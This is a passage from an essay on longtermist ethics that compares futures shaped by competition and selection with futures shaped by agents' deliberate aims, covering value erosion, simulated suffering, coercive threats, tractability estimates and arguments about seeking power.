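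Value erosion is compatible with progress. Suppose today's world has a value of 1, the best possible future 1,000, and the future that competition leads to 10. People in that future would be right to think life had improved enormously, but 99% of the possible value would have been lost. Bostrom defines an existential risk to include anything that drastically and permanently reduces humanity's potential, so this outcome would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody living in it noticed.

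### Suffering that someone allows or intends

Ending competition would not necessarily end suffering. Tomasik blames Darwinian competition for all the suffering there has ever been, but he warns that a future under deliberate control could also contain vast amounts of it. For instance, a civilization might simulate the evolution of life on Earth out of curiosity about its past. If the simulations were detailed enough to reproduce the animals' experiences, each would contain as much misery as the history it copied, and a civilization with the resources of many stars could run a great many.

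Suffering might also come from the way minds learn. Pain quickly teaches animals what to avoid, and Tomasik thinks future minds might need something like it even without competition. He expects they would need it less than competing minds would, because they could learn more slowly. Overall, he would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinism, though he thinks it would still be far from ideal.

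In these cases suffering is a side effect that someone tolerates, but agents with aims can also create it on purpose, as a threat. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have put to good use, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Flukes and bacteria can do harm, but they can't make threats, because a threat works only if whoever makes it knows what the victim cares about.

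A few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose it is a hundred times easier to create something terrible than something equally good. If agents spend 99% of all resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats, the harm slightly outweighs all the good. Forethought therefore thinks preventing such threats would be worthwhile even if it required considerable sacrifices. It admits that it hasn't studied the problem closely, and adds that few people write about it publicly, partly because explaining how threats work might encourage people to make them.

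Control has one advantage over selection. An owner who learns that her simulated animals are suffering can switch off the simulation, whereas a replicator that gave up a cruel but efficient method would lose ground to competitors that kept using it. But this advantage depends on the owner caring about the suffering, and if she doesn't, it may be harder to remove her than to outcompete a rival.

### What to study and what to do

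According to Christiano, someone who expects agents' aims to determine the long-run future might try to change what future people value or help altruists gain influence. He expected altruists to become much more influential anyway, so he was more concerned with avoiding disruptions in the meantime.

Those who expect selection to determine the long-run future would look instead at the conditions under which agents compete, such as which institutions let cooperative groups win and which kinds of mind need the fewest resources to run. Gómez-Emilsson proposes finding out which tasks happy minds do best, then promoting societies and technologies that rely on those tasks. He warns that the research could be dangerous, presumably because it might also reveal which tasks suffering minds do best.

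Before putting much effort into preventing value erosion, it is worth asking how much difference the effort could make. Assadi measures this as

tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, if people make an effort)

If the best reasonable effort would reduce the probability from 15% to 14.9%, the tractability is only 0.1 percentage points. Assadi suspects that this risk is less tractable than more immediate ones. However, if the future could be as large as many of these writers suppose, even that reduction could be worth a lot.

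Forethought uses a comparison to answer the argument that a narrow target gives everyone a reason to seek power. According to that argument, if only your values would lead to a future that is good by your own standards, you should want to control as much of it as possible. Suppose that nobody's values converge, that you hold a billionth of all power, and that the future will be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you held all of it. Increasing your power a hundredfold would be a remarkable achievement, but it would raise the value of the future by only about a millionth of what it would be if you held all power.

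Now suppose that people's values would largely converge, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

which is also a millionth. Forethought thinks that a lifetime of work could do better than that, so it recommends acting mainly as if values would converge. How much a lifetime of work can achieve is a guess, but the argument for seeking power is weaker still if selection decides the long run, because whoever gained the power would probably lose it again.

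Several choices make sense whichever process matters more. One is to improve rivals' ability to verify and enforce agreements. If agents decide the future, they will need to bargain over it, and if selection would otherwise decide it, enforceable agreements are among the few things that might restrain competition.

It would also help to learn which minds are conscious and what makes their lives go well. The owner of a trillion workers can't treat them well without knowing this. People who expect competition to determine which workers exist also need to know this to judge whether the outcome is worth preventing.

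On both views, preventing extinction makes sense for anyone who thinks the future will probably be more good than bad. Tomasik's examples show why some people might doubt this, and those people would put reducing the chance of enormous suffering first. Both groups should support measures against threats and cruel simulations, since hardly anyone wants a future full of misery.

Locusts are another case where acting early could be worthwhile, since nobody could bargain with them later. As far as anyone knows, none exist yet, so everyone who would lose to them could still agree not to create any. Carlsmith sees this as the standard answer, but the restrictions it might require disturb him. Banning a few extreme designs would sacrifice little, but banning every value system with some competitive edge would give the enforcers control over what everyone else may want, and they would need an edge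 of their own to keep that control.
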